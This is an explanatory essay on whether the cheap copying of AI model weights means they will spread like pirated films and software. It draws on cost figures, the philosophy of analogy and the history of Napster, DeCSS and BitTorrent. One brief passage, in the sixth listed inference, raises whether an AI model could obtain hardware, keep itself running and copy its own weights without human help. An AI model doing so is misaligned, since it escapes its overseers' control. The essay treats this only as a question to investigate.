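# Near-zero copying cost in software, the internet and AI model weights: which lessons carry over

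## What are model weights, and what does it cost to copy them?

An AI model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude is stored as a file of numbers, called weights, which together determine how the model answers what a user types. Anyone who has the file can copy it perfectly for very little money, as they could a computer program, a song, a film or a web page.

Millions of people pirated music and films, the US government spent years trying to stop strong encryption software from leaving the country, and programmers gave away the source code of whole operating systems. Writers on AI policy often infer from these cases that AI models will also spread everywhere, and that nobody will be able to recall them, because files cost nothing to copy. How far that reasoning holds depends a good deal on what weights are and what someone can do with a copy.

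### Weights, training and running

A model's weights are the numerical parameters that determine what output it gives for a given input, according to a 2024 report on openly released models by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department. In its own 2024 report on protecting weights from theft, the US research institute RAND used the word for all parameters produced by training. In practice, "a model with a trillion parameters" means a file containing a trillion learned numbers.

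Nobody writes these numbers by hand. For a language model, training starts from random values. A program takes a passage of text, cuts it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and uses the current weights to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The passage itself contains the right answer. The program scores the guess with a loss *L*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that in fact came next: a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, a probability of one in a hundred gives 4.6. It then works out, for every weight *w*, whether a slightly larger or smaller value would have reduced the loss, and moves each weight a small step in the better direction:

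w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂L/∂w

Here ∂L/∂w is the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, and η sets the size of the step. The program repeats this over an enormous amount of text. A.X K2, a South Korean model with 688 billion weights, was trained on about 8.5 trillion tokens, according to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026). Later stages of training use example conversations or tasks with checkable answers, and they also change only the weights.

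Running the model uses the weights without changing them. The computer loads them into memory, computes probabilities for the next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six arithmetic operations per weight per token and running takes about two, counting only the active weights. Many large models are "mixtures of experts", in which each token passes through a small part of the network. A.X K2 uses 33 billion of its 688 billion weights at a time, though the file has to hold them all. By that rule, training A.X K2 took roughly as much arithmetic as generating 25 trillion tokens with it. Anyone who obtains a finished file avoids the training computation but still needs expensive hardware to run a large model.

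The weights file does not contain everything that went into making the model. The training text, the training code and the record of failed experiments stay with the developer unless it publishes them too. The developers of Instella-MoE, a small model with 16 billion weights, published the weights along with the data mixtures, configurations and training code. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) reserves the term "fully open" for models released this way, to distinguish them from models that are only open-weight. A person who has only the weights can run and alter the model but cannot retrace how it was made.

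### Hosted, released, leaked

Most people use AI through hosted access, in which the weights stay on the provider's computers. The user sends a request through a web page or an API (a way for one program to send requests to another) and gets an answer. The provider can watch for misuse, change the model or close an account.

In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the file for download. According to NTIA, users can then alter the model, including by further training that removes its safeguards, and run it on their own or rented machines, where the developer cannot see how they use it. NTIA adds that the developer cannot take the release back. A platform such as Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, can delete its copy, but people who have already downloaded the file can still share it. The French company Mistral AI released its model Mixtral 8x7B over BitTorrent, a system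 in which users fetch pieces of a file from one another, so no single party controls the distribution.

A leak spreads the weights without the developer's consent, whether someone stole them or an authorised user broke the terms by sharing them. For someone who ends up with a copy, a leak differs from a release mainly in law. A developer can also restrict a release by giving the weights only to vetted researchers or attaching a licence that forbids certain uses, though NTIA notes that such licences can be hard to enforce.

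Companies that sell hosted access therefore guard the weights closely. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's chief information security officer, told VentureBeat in 2023 that he probably spent almost half his time "thinking about protecting that one file".

### First-copy cost and marginal cost

Economists have a standard way of describing why such a file is worth stealing. First-copy cost is what it takes to produce a good for the first time, and marginal cost is what one more unit adds. For a car, both are large. Carl Shapiro and Hal Varian, in *Information Rules* (1998), treated the gap between them as a basic feature of information goods: such goods are expensive to produce and cheap to reproduce, and the producer has sunk most of the cost by the time the first copy exists. Written out, the cost of *n* copies is

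C(n) = F + c · n

where *F* is the first-copy cost and *c* the marginal cost. Near-zero copying cost means that *c* is tiny beside *F*, not that *c* is literally nothing. It also matters who pays. The developer bears *F*, while someone who downloads the file, or steals it, faces *c* (plus, for the thief, the cost of the theft).

Quah (2003), in *Digital goods and the new economy*, listed five properties that distinguish digital goods, and weights have all of them. They are non-rival, meaning one person can use them without leaving less for others. They are infinitely expansible, since one copy can quickly become any number of copies at almost no cost. They are discrete, since they come in whole copies and half a file is of little use. They are aspatial, because the same file can be in Seoul and São Paulo at once. And they are recombinant, because people can build new digital goods out of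 old ones, as some do with weights by merging several models into one. The computer chips that run a model have none of these properties, and the capacity one user takes is unavailable to others.

### What a terabyte costs to move

Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026, has one trillion weights, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a survey that has since been expanded to cover later models. At one byte per weight, a model of that size makes a file of 1 terabyte (TB), or 8 trillion bits. A line that carries 1 gigabit (a billion bits) per second moves it in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours. One byte per weight is a convention. Two bytes are also common and double the file size, and users can shrink a model by storing each weight less precisely, with some loss of quality.

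Google Cloud's *All networking pricing* lists $0.12 per gibibyte (slightly more than a gigabyte) for roughly the first terabyte sent out of its network to North America or Europe each month. At that retail price, sending the copy costs about $112, and receiving it is free.

Large network operators pay far less. Boudreau (2026), in *IP Transit Pricing in 2026*, put the lowest wholesale offers in the most competitive markets at $0.03 a month for each megabit per second of capacity. At full use, one megabit per second carries about 324 gigabytes a month, so a terabyte costs roughly 9 cents. The actual cost per terabyte is higher because nobody keeps a line full around the clock.

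Training produces the first copy of a model's weights. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimated the cost of training Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI. Its researchers put the training at 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips and multiplied that by a rental price of around $2 an hour. They also calculated the cost from the hardware's purchase price, its depreciation and the electricity. Both methods gave a median of $490 million, which is about 4.4 million times $112 and about 5 billion times the wholesale price.

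These ratios are rough. Epoch AI acknowledges that xAI's public statements about the training were often vague, and xAI had not published a description of the model when *Grok 4 Shows Impressive Smarts, Questionable Behavior* (2025) gave its size as 1.7 trillion parameters. If that figure is right, the copy costs about $184 at retail and the ratio drops to 2.7 million.

A bigger problem is that $490 million leaves out much of the first-copy cost. Before the final training run, a developer pays for experiments, synthetic data and models that it never releases. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimated that final runs took only 9.6% of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on computing for research and development in 2024. Developers also pay research staff, who made up 29–49% of the cost of developing a model in a separate Epoch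 AI study of training costs. The cost of the most expensive training run has also risen roughly tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, according to Dror Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, a chart of Epoch AI's data up to July 2026.

Not every model costs this much. Applying the six-operations rule to A.X K2, with the chip speeds, efficiency and rental prices that Denain and Wu assume for Chinese developers, gives a cost of between $2 million and $10 million for its final run. This is a rough estimate, not the developer's figure. Copying the model's 688 gigabytes at Google's retail price would cost about $77. The first copy therefore costs at least 25,000 times as much as the next one, even without counting failed experiments and salaries.

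Weights are still large files in absolute terms. PGP, the encryption program that Phil Zimmermann released in 1991, fitted on a 1.44-megabyte floppy disk. A film on a single-layer DVD takes up to 4.7 gigabytes. Kimi K3, Moonshot AI's successor to K2.5, is far larger, with 2.8 trillion parameters. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) reports that the company presented it at launch as an open model with weights scheduled for public release.

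| File | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Retail price to send, at Google Cloud's rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early encryption program | at most 1.44 MB | about a hundredth of a second | far below one cent |
| Film on a single-layer DVD | up to 4.7 GB | 38 seconds | $0.53 |
| Instella-MoE, at one byte per weight | 16 GB | 2 minutes | $1.79 |
| One-trillion-weight model, at one byte per weight | 1 TB | 2.2 hours | $112 |
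| Kimi K3, at one byte per weight | 2.8 TB | 6.2 hours | $297 |

The trillion-weight model would fill about 210 DVDs, or nearly 700,000 floppy disks. But networks have become faster as files have grown. A 14.4-kilobit-per-second modem of the early 1990s took about 14 minutes to transfer the contents of a full floppy disk, and a 1-megabit home connection of the early 2000s took over ten hours for a full DVD. A gigabit line today can download a trillion-weight model in less time than that DVD took, and a small model like Instella-MoE in a few minutes. At 100 megabits per second, the large model takes most of a day, which is inconvenient but hardly prevents copying.

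### Copying, rebuilding and distillation

People usually worry about, or hope for, the spread of a capability, meaning that more people can do what a certain model can do. Copying the weights is one way to spread it, because the recipient gets a model with the same abilities for only the cost of the transfer. But a low copying cost does not guarantee that many people will use the model. GitHub, the code-sharing platform, argued in a comment to NTIA that most things people post publicly stay obscure until other platforms bring users to them.

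Rebuilding a model is slower and costs more than copying its weights. A second developer trains an equivalent model, using whatever it can learn about how the first one works. A.X K2 is arguably an example. Training it from scratch, as part of a national "Sovereign AI" effort, required chips, data and engineers but no one else's weights. Its developers report that it is competitive with leading open-weight models.

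In principle, a follower should be able to match a pioneer's model for less money. Denain and Wu argue that ideas spread through publications and rumours, and that a rival who knows something is possible has a better idea of where to put its effort. A company that can skip the exploration should spend a larger share of its research computing on final training runs. They tested this on two Chinese companies whose stock-market filings disclosed the spending. MiniMax's share was 22.6%, well above OpenAI's 9.6%, which fits the prediction. Z.ai's was 12.3%, which does not clearly fit it, and MiniMax's own share falls to about 12% without its video models. With three companies and wide error bars, Denain and Wu reasonably call the evidence inconclusive.

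In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. This too produces new weights, and the developer must still pay for the training, but it needs only the older model's answers, so hosted access can be enough. Distillation is often an ordinary and legitimate step in training. Instella-MoE's developers, for example, distilled from several "teacher" models. It can also happen against the provider's wishes. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from its model Claude.

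The near-zero cost of copying applies directly only to the weights file. The $112 transfer price does not measure how long a rival would need to rebuild a model, or how much of the model's ability would survive distillation. Even if the weights were perfectly secured, rivals could still read the published research, and customers could still train models on the answers they receive.

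## When does a shared fact justify an inference from one technology to another?

People who expect AI models to spread like pirated films are reasoning by analogy. They know how one thing behaved and expect another that resembles it to behave the same way. Writers on AI policy often reason like this. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology, and RAND has compared AI with encryption and other technologies.

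*AI is (not) the new* (2026), a workshop paper on the cultural effects of AI, warns that loose comparisons lead governments to apply old remedies to a technology that works differently. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) draws on the history of oil and tobacco companies that misrepresented important data while the public debated what to do about them, but adds that AI need not follow the same path. That caveat is sensible, but readers still need a way to tell which lessons from tobacco carry over.

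### Bare analogy

The simplest form of the argument is very old. The philosopher John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, takes his version from a 1936 logic textbook by George Joyce and calls it bare analogy:

S1 is P.
S2 resembles S1 in being M.
Therefore, S2 is P.

In the argument about AI models, S1 is pirated films, S2 is model weights, M is "cheap to copy" and P is "beyond anyone's control".

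Arguments of this form have often misled intelligent people, and Norton lists examples. The moon has depressions that look like seas, and Mars has lines that look like canals, but there is no water in either. Heat flows from hot places to cold ones much as a fluid would, so physicists concluded that heat, like a fluid, is never created or destroyed. By the mid-nineteenth century, James Joule and others had shown that heat converts into work. Sound and water waves need something to travel through, so light, which is also a wave, seemed to need an "ether", but Einstein's theory of relativity gave physicists little reason to believe in one.

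Joyce saw the problem and added that the argument is good only if M causes P. Norton replies that this condition would not have kept the physicists from their mistake, because if heat were a fluid, that would explain very well why it flows from hot to cold. Handbooks of logic also warn against "false analogies", but their readers can spot them only because they already know that the conclusions turned out to be wrong.

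Counting similarities does not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) rejects the rule that every similarity strengthens an analogical argument and every difference weakens it, using an example from the philosopher Peter Achinstein. The relation "has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical laws as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, so the rule gives some support to the conclusion that congruent line segments do too, which nobody would accept.

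Textbook rules of thumb for judging analogies can also conflict. In 1785 Thomas Reid argued that other planets might have life, since they orbit the sun and turn on an axis as the Earth does, and several have moons. Susan Stebbing thought the argument had some merit because its conclusion was modest. John Stuart Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets.

### Galileo and the mountains of the moon

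Norton concludes that no universal schema separates good analogies from bad ones. In his "material" theory of induction, a fact about the particular domain justifies an inference. For an analogy, this fact must cover both systems, and he calls it the fact of analogy. It must include a property of the second system that is enough, or nearly enough, to yield the conclusion, so similarity between the two systems is not sufficient by itself.

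His clearest case is Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon, published in 1610. Galileo watched the line between the bright and dark parts of the waxing moon through his telescope. The line was ragged, and points of light appeared in the dark region ahead of it, grew, and joined the bright part as the line advanced. He remarked that on Earth the rising sun lights the mountain peaks while the plains are still in shadow, and he concluded that the bright points were peaks.

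This looks like bare analogy, but the fact of analogy, as Norton reconstructs it, is that the moving dark patterns on the moon are shadows, formed as shadows on Earth are, by sunlight travelling in straight lines. Given that fact, the rest is geometry. A ray grazes the moon's surface at the edge of the bright region and goes straight on until it strikes a peak a distance *d* away. If the moon has radius *R* and the peak has height *h*, Pythagoras gives

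(R + h)² = R² + d²

Galileo saw peaks light up more than a twentieth of the moon's diameter ahead of the line between light and dark. If the distance *d* is a twentieth of the diameter, or *R*/10, the height *h* is about half a per cent of the radius, or roughly five miles, compared with Galileo's own figure of four.

This argument depends on the moon being an uneven body lit from one side, and hardly at all on the Earth. Norton points out that Galileo could just as well have described someone turning their face towards a lantern, with the tip of the nose catching the light first.

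The risk is in accepting that the two cases share the fact. Galileo had to assume that only mountains were producing the moving patterns he saw on the moon, yet he suspected that some dense substance covered the moon and affected the light. If it had bent sunlight strongly enough, the mountains he inferred could have been a kind of mirage.

Engineers treat some analogies as claims to test by measurement. When hot gas flows through a tube, friction slows it and it loses heat to the walls. The "Reynolds analogy" is the assumption that these two processes work in the same way, which implies that f/8 = St, where *f* measures friction and *St* measures heat transfer. The equation would let engineers calculate heat transfer, which is hard to measure, from friction, which is easy to measure. But it holds only roughly for gases in turbulent flow, and it fails for liquids and for smooth flow.

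A comparison can also support some conclusions about an object but not others. In the 1930s physicists modelled the atomic nucleus as a drop of liquid. In a standard textbook, John Blatt and Victor Weisskopf listed the resemblances and differences. Rather than weigh the lists against each other, they compared the model's predictions with experiment. The model got the energy levels of nuclei badly wrong but did well at reproducing the limit beyond which a nucleus becomes unstable and splits. Similarly, software and model weights could be alike enough for some of the usual conclusions but too different for the rest.

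### Bartha's model and his objection

The philosopher Paul Bartha, who wrote the encyclopedia entry that dismisses the counting rule, agrees with Norton that no universal logic of analogy exists but thinks Norton gives up too much. *Norton's material theory of analogy* (Bartha, 2020) defends a middle position that he calls the articulation model.

Bartha's model has two requirements. There must be a clearly stated connection in the source (the familiar case) between some of its features and the outcome of interest, and there must be no compelling reason to deny that the connection could extend to the target (the new case). To apply the model, one lists the critical factors, which are the features that the connection in the source depends on. At least one of them must be known to have a counterpart in the target, and none may be known to lack one. If an argument passes, its conclusion is plausible,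 which for Bartha means worth investigating.

One of his examples comes from geometry. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. If the sides are *x* and *y*, and x + y = c, the area is x(c − x), which is greatest when x = c/2. One might guess that of all boxes with a fixed total edge length, the cube has the largest volume. The proof for rectangles uses formulas for the perimeter and the area, and a theorem about where a function reaches its maximum. All three have counterparts for boxes, so the guess is a good one, and it is true.

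Bartha's test is just as useful for rejecting arguments. Pirated films spread partly because they were cheap to copy, but also because many people owned devices that could play them. If most people lack the hardware to run a large model, a critical factor is missing, and a prediction that everyone will soon run one fails the test, however cheap the file is to copy.

Bartha's main objection to Norton is that people often discover the fact of analogy only at the end of an inquiry, so it cannot have justified the inquiry at the start. We can make the guess about cubes before anyone proves a general theorem about boxes in any number of dimensions. Another example is the attempt by the physicists George Stokes and George Johnstone Stoney to explain why hydrogen gives off light only at certain frequencies. They suggested that something in it vibrates like a tuning fork or a string, and so expected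 to find whole-number ratios between the frequencies. They had no independent evidence that atoms behave like tuning forks, since that was what they were trying to find out. On Norton's account their inference had no warrant, but Bartha thinks it was reasonable to look for those ratios.

Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, accepts nearly all of this but denies that it undermines his account. He says he is explaining what makes an inference good, not how scientists arrive at it. A scientist may rely on a fact of analogy without being able to state it, just as people can reason correctly without having studied logic. But the fact has to be true. Norton considers Stoney's inference a fallacy because hydrogen's frequencies come from quantum jumps and have nothing to do with strings or tuning forks.

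The reply is consistent, but it does little to help someone in Stoney's position, who could not have known in 1871 that he was committing a fallacy. Governments deciding what to do about AI models are often in that position. They can use Bartha's test to decide which comparisons deserve serious study. Before relying on a prediction, they should also ask Norton's question and find out whether the fact behind the prediction is true.

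### Does copying cost escape the objection?

Bartha grants that Norton's theory works well when the fact of analogy is easy to identify, has independent support, and is not itself the conclusion of the argument. Near-zero copying cost meets all three conditions. It is easy to state, and anyone can check it for model weights by reading a price list for network traffic, without having heard of file sharing. It is also a fact about cost, while the conclusions people draw from it are about who will end up with the file and what they will do with it. Unlike the supposed tuning forks inside hydrogen, cheap copying was known in both domains before anyone compared them.

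Norton requires the fact of analogy to be strong enough to support the inference, but near-zero copying cost proves little by itself. It implies only that someone who has the file and wants another copy can make one for very little money. It does not determine who has the file, whether they want to share it, whether anyone will stop them, or what a recipient can do with it.

Filling those gaps requires further facts. Some, such as how much memory a given model needs, are as easy to check as the price of a transfer. Others concern how people behave, such as whether they will keep sharing a file under threat of prosecution, and Bartha's objection applies again to these. The claim that people will treat model weights as they treated films is a guess about the behavior in question, and evidence about films alone cannot establish it.

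Hatz defends looser comparisons. Many of the works she reviewed borrow concepts from nuclear strategy, look for policies that would fail, or revive ambitious proposals that people would otherwise dismiss, and none of this requires AI to resemble nuclear weapons closely. For example, Sastry and colleagues develop the idea of controlling advanced chips much as states control uranium. They concede that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to the release of trained model weights, which could undermine controls on hardware. Hatz is right that such comparisons can be useful, and a mismatch like this one is worth discovering. But they produce proposals or warnings that someone must then examine, whereas a prediction that model weights will spread as software did needs a warrant.

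### Six inferences from cheap copying

People usually draw six conclusions from the fact that files are cheap to copy. None follows from the cost alone.

1. **One escaped copy is enough.** Cheap copying makes this possible, because everyone who receives a perfect copy can supply others. But someone has to be willing to offer the file, strangers have to be able to find it, and they need some way to check that it is genuine. The escaped copy must also be complete and usable without the owner's servers or keys. An encrypted file can circulate for years and be worthless to everyone who lacks the key.

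2. **A release cannot be undone.** This requires copies outside the developer's control that keep working without the developer's help, and at least one holder who will keep a copy and go on sharing it.

3. **Rules against copying do not stop determined users.** For this to hold, a source of the file must survive. The user must be able to do without anyone who obeys the rules, such as a website, a payment company or a firm that rents out chips. The punishment must also be mild or unlikely enough for the user to risk it. "Determined" needs a definition too, or the claim is true by default, since one can always say that a user who gave up was not determined enough. And rules that fail against a determined few may still stop everyone else.

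4. **Restrictions move supply abroad.** There must be a foreign supplier with a reason to supply, a government that lets it, and customers who can reach it. It also matters whether the supplier is copying or rebuilding. An existing file crosses a border for the price of a transfer. A supplier that has to train an equivalent model must pay a first-copy cost of its own. Cheap copying is good evidence about where existing files can go and very weak evidence about where new models will come from.

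5. **Whoever has the file has the capability.** The file must contain everything that the capability depends on, and the holder must have suitable hardware and know how to use it. In 1991 an ordinary personal computer and a floppy disk were enough to encrypt a message. Someone with a trillion-weight model on a hard drive may own no machine that can load it, and can rent one only if its owner agrees.

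6. **Use grows only as far as people want and operate copies.** This is the reassuring one. A film that nobody plays has no effect on anyone, and a million copies of a program do nothing until people start them. The conclusion holds as long as copies stay idle without an operator and do not make further copies on their own. Computer worms, which copy themselves from machine to machine, are already an exception among ordinary programs. For an AI model, the facts to establish are whether it could obtain hardware, keep itself running and copy its own weights without a person's help.

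People often combine two claims without noticing. Someone who argues that a single leak would put a dangerous ability in everyone's hands assumes both that one escaped copy is enough for the file to spread and that whoever has the file has the capability. The second claim can be false even if the file spreads to a million people, because they may not be able to do anything with it.

### One inference, argued twice

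The claim that a release cannot be undone is a good one to work through, because it is often true and the usual argument for it is still bad. As a bare analogy it runs:

Nobody can recall a film once it is on the internet. Like a film, model weights cost almost nothing to copy, so nobody can recall them once a developer has released them.

The same argument would have worked for electronic books. In 2009 Amazon deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindle e-readers after learning that the company selling them did not hold the rights. An e-book costs even less to copy than a film, but Amazon could recall this one because it still controlled the devices that stored it.

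With its warranting facts stated, the argument is longer:

People outside the developer's control hold complete copies of the weights, and those copies work without anything further from the developer. At least one holder will keep a copy and go on sharing it, whatever the developer or a court demands. The developer therefore cannot make the weights unavailable.

The argument no longer refers to the film, much as Galileo's argument no longer refers to the Earth. Every premise is now about model weights, and someone can check it. The first two hold for an ordinary open-weight release. With hosted access, the first is false, so the argument fails.

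The third premise is about people, and it depends heavily on how many of them there are. Suppose that *n* people hold the file and that each, when asked, deletes it with probability *q*, whatever the others do. The chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − qⁿ

Suppose also that each holder is very likely to comply, with *q* = 0.99. If the developer gave the weights to ten vetted researchers, the chance that a copy survives would be a little under 10%. If a thousand people downloaded them from a public website, it would be above 99.99%. The file and the cost of copying it are the same in both cases, so the bare analogy leads to the same conclusion.

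The numbers are only an illustration. Real holders influence one another, so ten researchers at one university might all comply or all refuse. A copy on a disk in someone's drawer is also not much use to the public, so a developer might make a model hard to find without destroying every copy.

Copying cost still matters here because it affects *n*. When a download costs next to nothing, a public release can reach thousands of holders in a few days. A developer can keep the number of holders small by choosing the recipients and binding them by contract, but any recipient can still pass the file to everyone else at almost no cost.

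## What did software and media piracy show about files that cost nothing to copy?

In 2002 four engineers at Microsoft predicted that people would go on copying songs, films and programs whatever the industry did to stop them. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the networks and tools that people use to share digital files, from file-sharing programs to friends swapping discs. (The word has since come to mean hidden parts of the internet.) Their prediction resembles the bare argument from cheap copying, but they spelled out what else it depended on. They began with three assumptions:

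1. Some of the people who receive any widely distributed file will have it in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy files if they can and if the files interest them.
3. Fast connections link the users.

The first assumption means that no copy protection will stop every copy. Among a million buyers of a film, a few will know how to break the protection, or someone will copy the film before the studio applies it. Under the other two assumptions, that copy then spreads to everyone who wants it.

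The authors also listed five things that a darknet needs in order to work:

1. **Input:** a way to put new files in, such as software that copies a CD to a hard drive.
2. **Transmission:** a network that carries copies to users.
3. **Output:** devices, found everywhere, that can play or run the files.
4. **Search:** a way for users to find what they want.
5. **Storage:** space to keep files for a long time, so that the person who first supplied one need not go on supplying it.

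This account has two limits. First, the authors assumed that people already had suitable devices. They considered proposals to make those devices check files for hidden marks, called watermarks, and refuse to play unlicensed copies, but they expected such schemes to fail. Second, they used "widely distributed" to mean sold or given to thousands or millions of practically anonymous people, and they expressly excluded military, industrial and personal secrets.

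Model weights that a company keeps on its own servers are an industrial secret in this sense. They may still leak, but the darknet argument gives no reason to expect it. An open-weight release satisfies the argument's first assumption on the day it comes out. A later section covers the separate question of whether enough people have machines that can run the file.

### DeCSS and the broken lock

Film studios and software companies put much of their effort into the input stage. They used digital rights management (DRM), meaning encryption and other locks that let a customer use a file but not pass it on. Biddle and colleagues asked whether each lock was "break once, break everywhere", that is, whether someone who had defeated it on one machine could show everyone else how to do the same. If not, every pirate would have to break it for themselves. But even then, the lock could not protect a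 particular film for long, because one successful pirate could share the unlocked copy.

In 1999 programmers released DeCSS, a small program that removed the encryption on DVDs. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a US law of 1998, prohibited such tools, and in 2000 a federal judge in New York barred the hacker magazine *2600* from publishing DeCSS. Biddle and colleagues report that the code spread anyway, through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts. The studios could not easily switch to better encryption, because new discs had to work in the players people already owned.

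Yet DVDs sold extremely well. In 2002 a film was still a very large download, while renting the disc from a shop cost only a few dollars. The four engineers thought that only very determined or very thrifty people would bother with the download. Breaking the discs' copy protection let everyone copy films, but for some years most people had little reason to do it.

### Napster's directory

Legal action did far more damage to people's ability to find files than to their ability to copy them. The first large collections of MP3 music files sat on ordinary web servers, often at universities or companies, and copyright holders soon got most of them removed by sending threatening letters. Napster, which started in 1999, stored no music. Songs stayed on users' computers, which exchanged files directly, and the company ran only a directory of who had what. At its peak, the directory listed about 80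 million songs, according to *File Sharing, Network Architecture, and Copyright Enforcement* (Klumpp, 2013).

Record companies sued Napster in 2000. Napster's lawyers relied on a 1984 Supreme Court decision that protected Sony's video recorders because they had substantial lawful uses. The appeals court still held Napster liable. Boyle (2008) explains in *The Public Domain* that the court ruled this way because Napster knew of specific infringing files on its system, could have blocked access to them, and failed to do so.

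The courts first ordered Napster to block certain searches, such as those for the band Metallica, and then to police its whole index. As the index shrank, users left, which removed their songs from the network and made it even less attractive. Napster closed in July 2001. The songs stayed on users' hard drives, but tens of millions of people had lost the index they used to find one another.

A group of anonymous developers copied Napster's protocol and built OpenNap, which spread the directory of files over many small servers with different owners. But the record industry threatened the owners with lawsuits in 2002, and most of them shut their servers down.

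### Suing the users of Gnutella

Gnutella, released in 2000, had no directory to attack. A user's program sent a request for a song to a few other computers, which passed it on to others, and so on across the network. No company ran the network, and anyone could write a program that used it.

Biddle and colleagues nevertheless saw two weaknesses. Most users downloaded files without offering any, so a tiny fraction of the machines supplied most of the music. Those who did share were not anonymous, because anyone who could download from a computer could also find its internet address. The record industry's lawyers could do this too, and in 2003 they began suing individual users of FastTrack, a similar network.

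The industry went after people who shared files and left those who only downloaded them alone. Klumpp uses a small game to show why this made sense. Suppose that a download is worth *V* to a user, and that sharing carries an expected legal cost *r*, which is the chance of a lawsuit multiplied by what it would cost. If the other player shares, someone who both shares and downloads gets

V − r

while someone who only downloads gets the full *V*. Any risk above zero is therefore a reason to stop sharing. Had the industry sued downloaders, users would have had a reason to stop only once *r* exceeded *V*.

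The industry never had more than 700 defendants at one time. Suppose five million people were sharing files and a lawsuit cost each defendant $5,000.

The expected cost *r* would then be about 70 cents. In the game, that is enough to make everyone switch off sharing, leaving nothing to download, even though nobody would give up free music to save 70 cents.

Some people did stop sharing files. In a Pew telephone survey, the proportion of US internet users who admitted to sharing files fell by about half during 2003, although the lawsuits also gave people a good reason to lie about it. The numbers of users and files on both networks kept growing, and the industry announced in late 2008 that it would stop suing individuals.

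The game was probably misleading because it has only two players, each of whom needs the other's files. In a network of millions, a few stubborn people can supply everyone else. Klumpp cites a 2010 study by Joe Cox and colleagues, who found that the people who first put a file on a network tended to think they would never be caught or to see sharing as a kind of philanthropy.

Companies that made file-sharing programs were easier targets. In 2005 the Supreme Court held Grokster, which made a program for the FastTrack network, liable for encouraging its users to infringe copyright. In 2010 a court ordered the maker of LimeWire, a popular program for the Gnutella network, to disable it remotely. Older versions could not be disabled this way and kept working, and other programmers built a "Pirate Edition" of LimeWire.

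Both networks eventually failed for other reasons. Overpeer, a firm working for copyright holders, flooded FastTrack with fake songs. FastTrack identified each file by a short digital signature, but its method was weak enough that Overpeer could make useless files with the same signatures as real ones. By 2005 the network was almost unusable, and its users had moved to Gnutella and BitTorrent, which checked files more carefully. Gnutella later became overloaded as search requests took up more and more of its traffic.

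BitTorrent removed the option of downloading without sharing, because its users pass on pieces of a file while they are still receiving the rest. A small legal risk therefore no longer turns sharers into freeloaders, and the risk stops them from sharing only if it is large enough to make them leave the network. In a game with two users, if one thinks the other is equally likely to take part or stay away, taking part is worth *V*/2 − *r* on average, where *V* is the value of the download and *r* is the legal risk. To keep that user away, *r* must exceed half of *V*.

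BitTorrent did need websites where users could find files, and Swedish police raided the largest, The Pirate Bay, in 2006. The site was back within days, and the publicity helped to more than double its registered users. A court later convicted four people connected with it, but the site stayed up. Megaupload, which kept users' files on its own servers, never reopened after US authorities seized servers in 2012. Klumpp concludes that lawsuits consistently targeted the most centralised part of a network. Where one company controlled an essential part, a lawsuit could close the whole service.

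### How much did people copy?

Nobody can count illegal copies directly, so every estimate depends on a model or a survey. In a well-known early attempt, Givon, Mahajan and Muller (1995), in *Software piracy*, studied monthly UK shipments of personal computers, spreadsheets and word processors from January 1987 to August 1992. They assumed that people take up a program because of advertising or because someone who already has it recommends it. If *N* people own computers, *X* of them have bought the program and *Y* have pirated it, then in each period

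new buyers = [a + α(b₁X + b₂Y)/N] · (N − X − Y)

new pirates = (1 − α) · [(b₁X + b₂Y)/N] · (N − X − Y)

The last factor is the number of computer owners who do not yet have the program. Advertising persuades a share *a* of them to buy it. b₁ and b₂ measure how much buyers and pirates, respectively, influence everyone else, and α is the share of the people they persuade who pay for the program. With the values that best fitted the shipments, six out of every seven users had pirated copies, but pirates had also persuaded more than 80% of the new buyers.

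One study's estimates suggest that piracy was a form of free advertising. However, its data contained only legal sales. As Waters (2013) points out in *Variable marginal propensities to pirate and the diffusion of computer software*, the study estimated the number of pirates by finding the number that made its model's sales curve match the real one. The study also gave no margins of error for its estimates.

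Waters analysed the same data with a method that supplied standard errors. For spreadsheets, he again found that pirates drove the spread of the program. For word processors, his preferred version of the model suggested the opposite, that piracy merely replaced sales. His estimates are also imprecise. When he let people's tendency to pirate change over time, the standard error on the influence of spreadsheet pirates was about seven times the estimate. Pirates may well have recruited paying customers, but these data cannot establish how many.

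The software industry's own figures are much better known. BSA's *Software Management* (2018), a survey by the industry's trade group, put the unlicensed share of software on personal computers at 37% in 2017. As BSA's *Methodology* explains, the research firm IDC gets this figure by subtraction:

installed programs = computers that received software × programs per computer

legal programs = software revenue / average price

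unlicensed share = (installed − legal) / installed

Small errors can change the estimated share of unlicensed software a good deal. Suppose 100 computers received ten programs each and software companies earned $31,500. If the average price was $50, people acquired 630 of the 1,000 programs legally, and 37% were unlicensed. If the average price was $45, the unlicensed share drops to 30%.

The number of programs per computer is also uncertain. IDC surveyed more than 20,000 users in 32 countries and estimated the figure for other countries from similar ones. *On the Reliability of Software Piracy Statistics* criticises earlier estimates because BSA's previous consultant started from US market research and did not explain whether it had adjusted the numbers for other countries. BSA replaced that consultant with IDC in 2003 and the method changed, so the long-run trend is doubtful. The older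 estimate for 1996 was 225 million pirated copies out of 523 million new business applications, or 43%, according to Computerworld's *Software industry's theoretical loss to piracy down last year* (1997).

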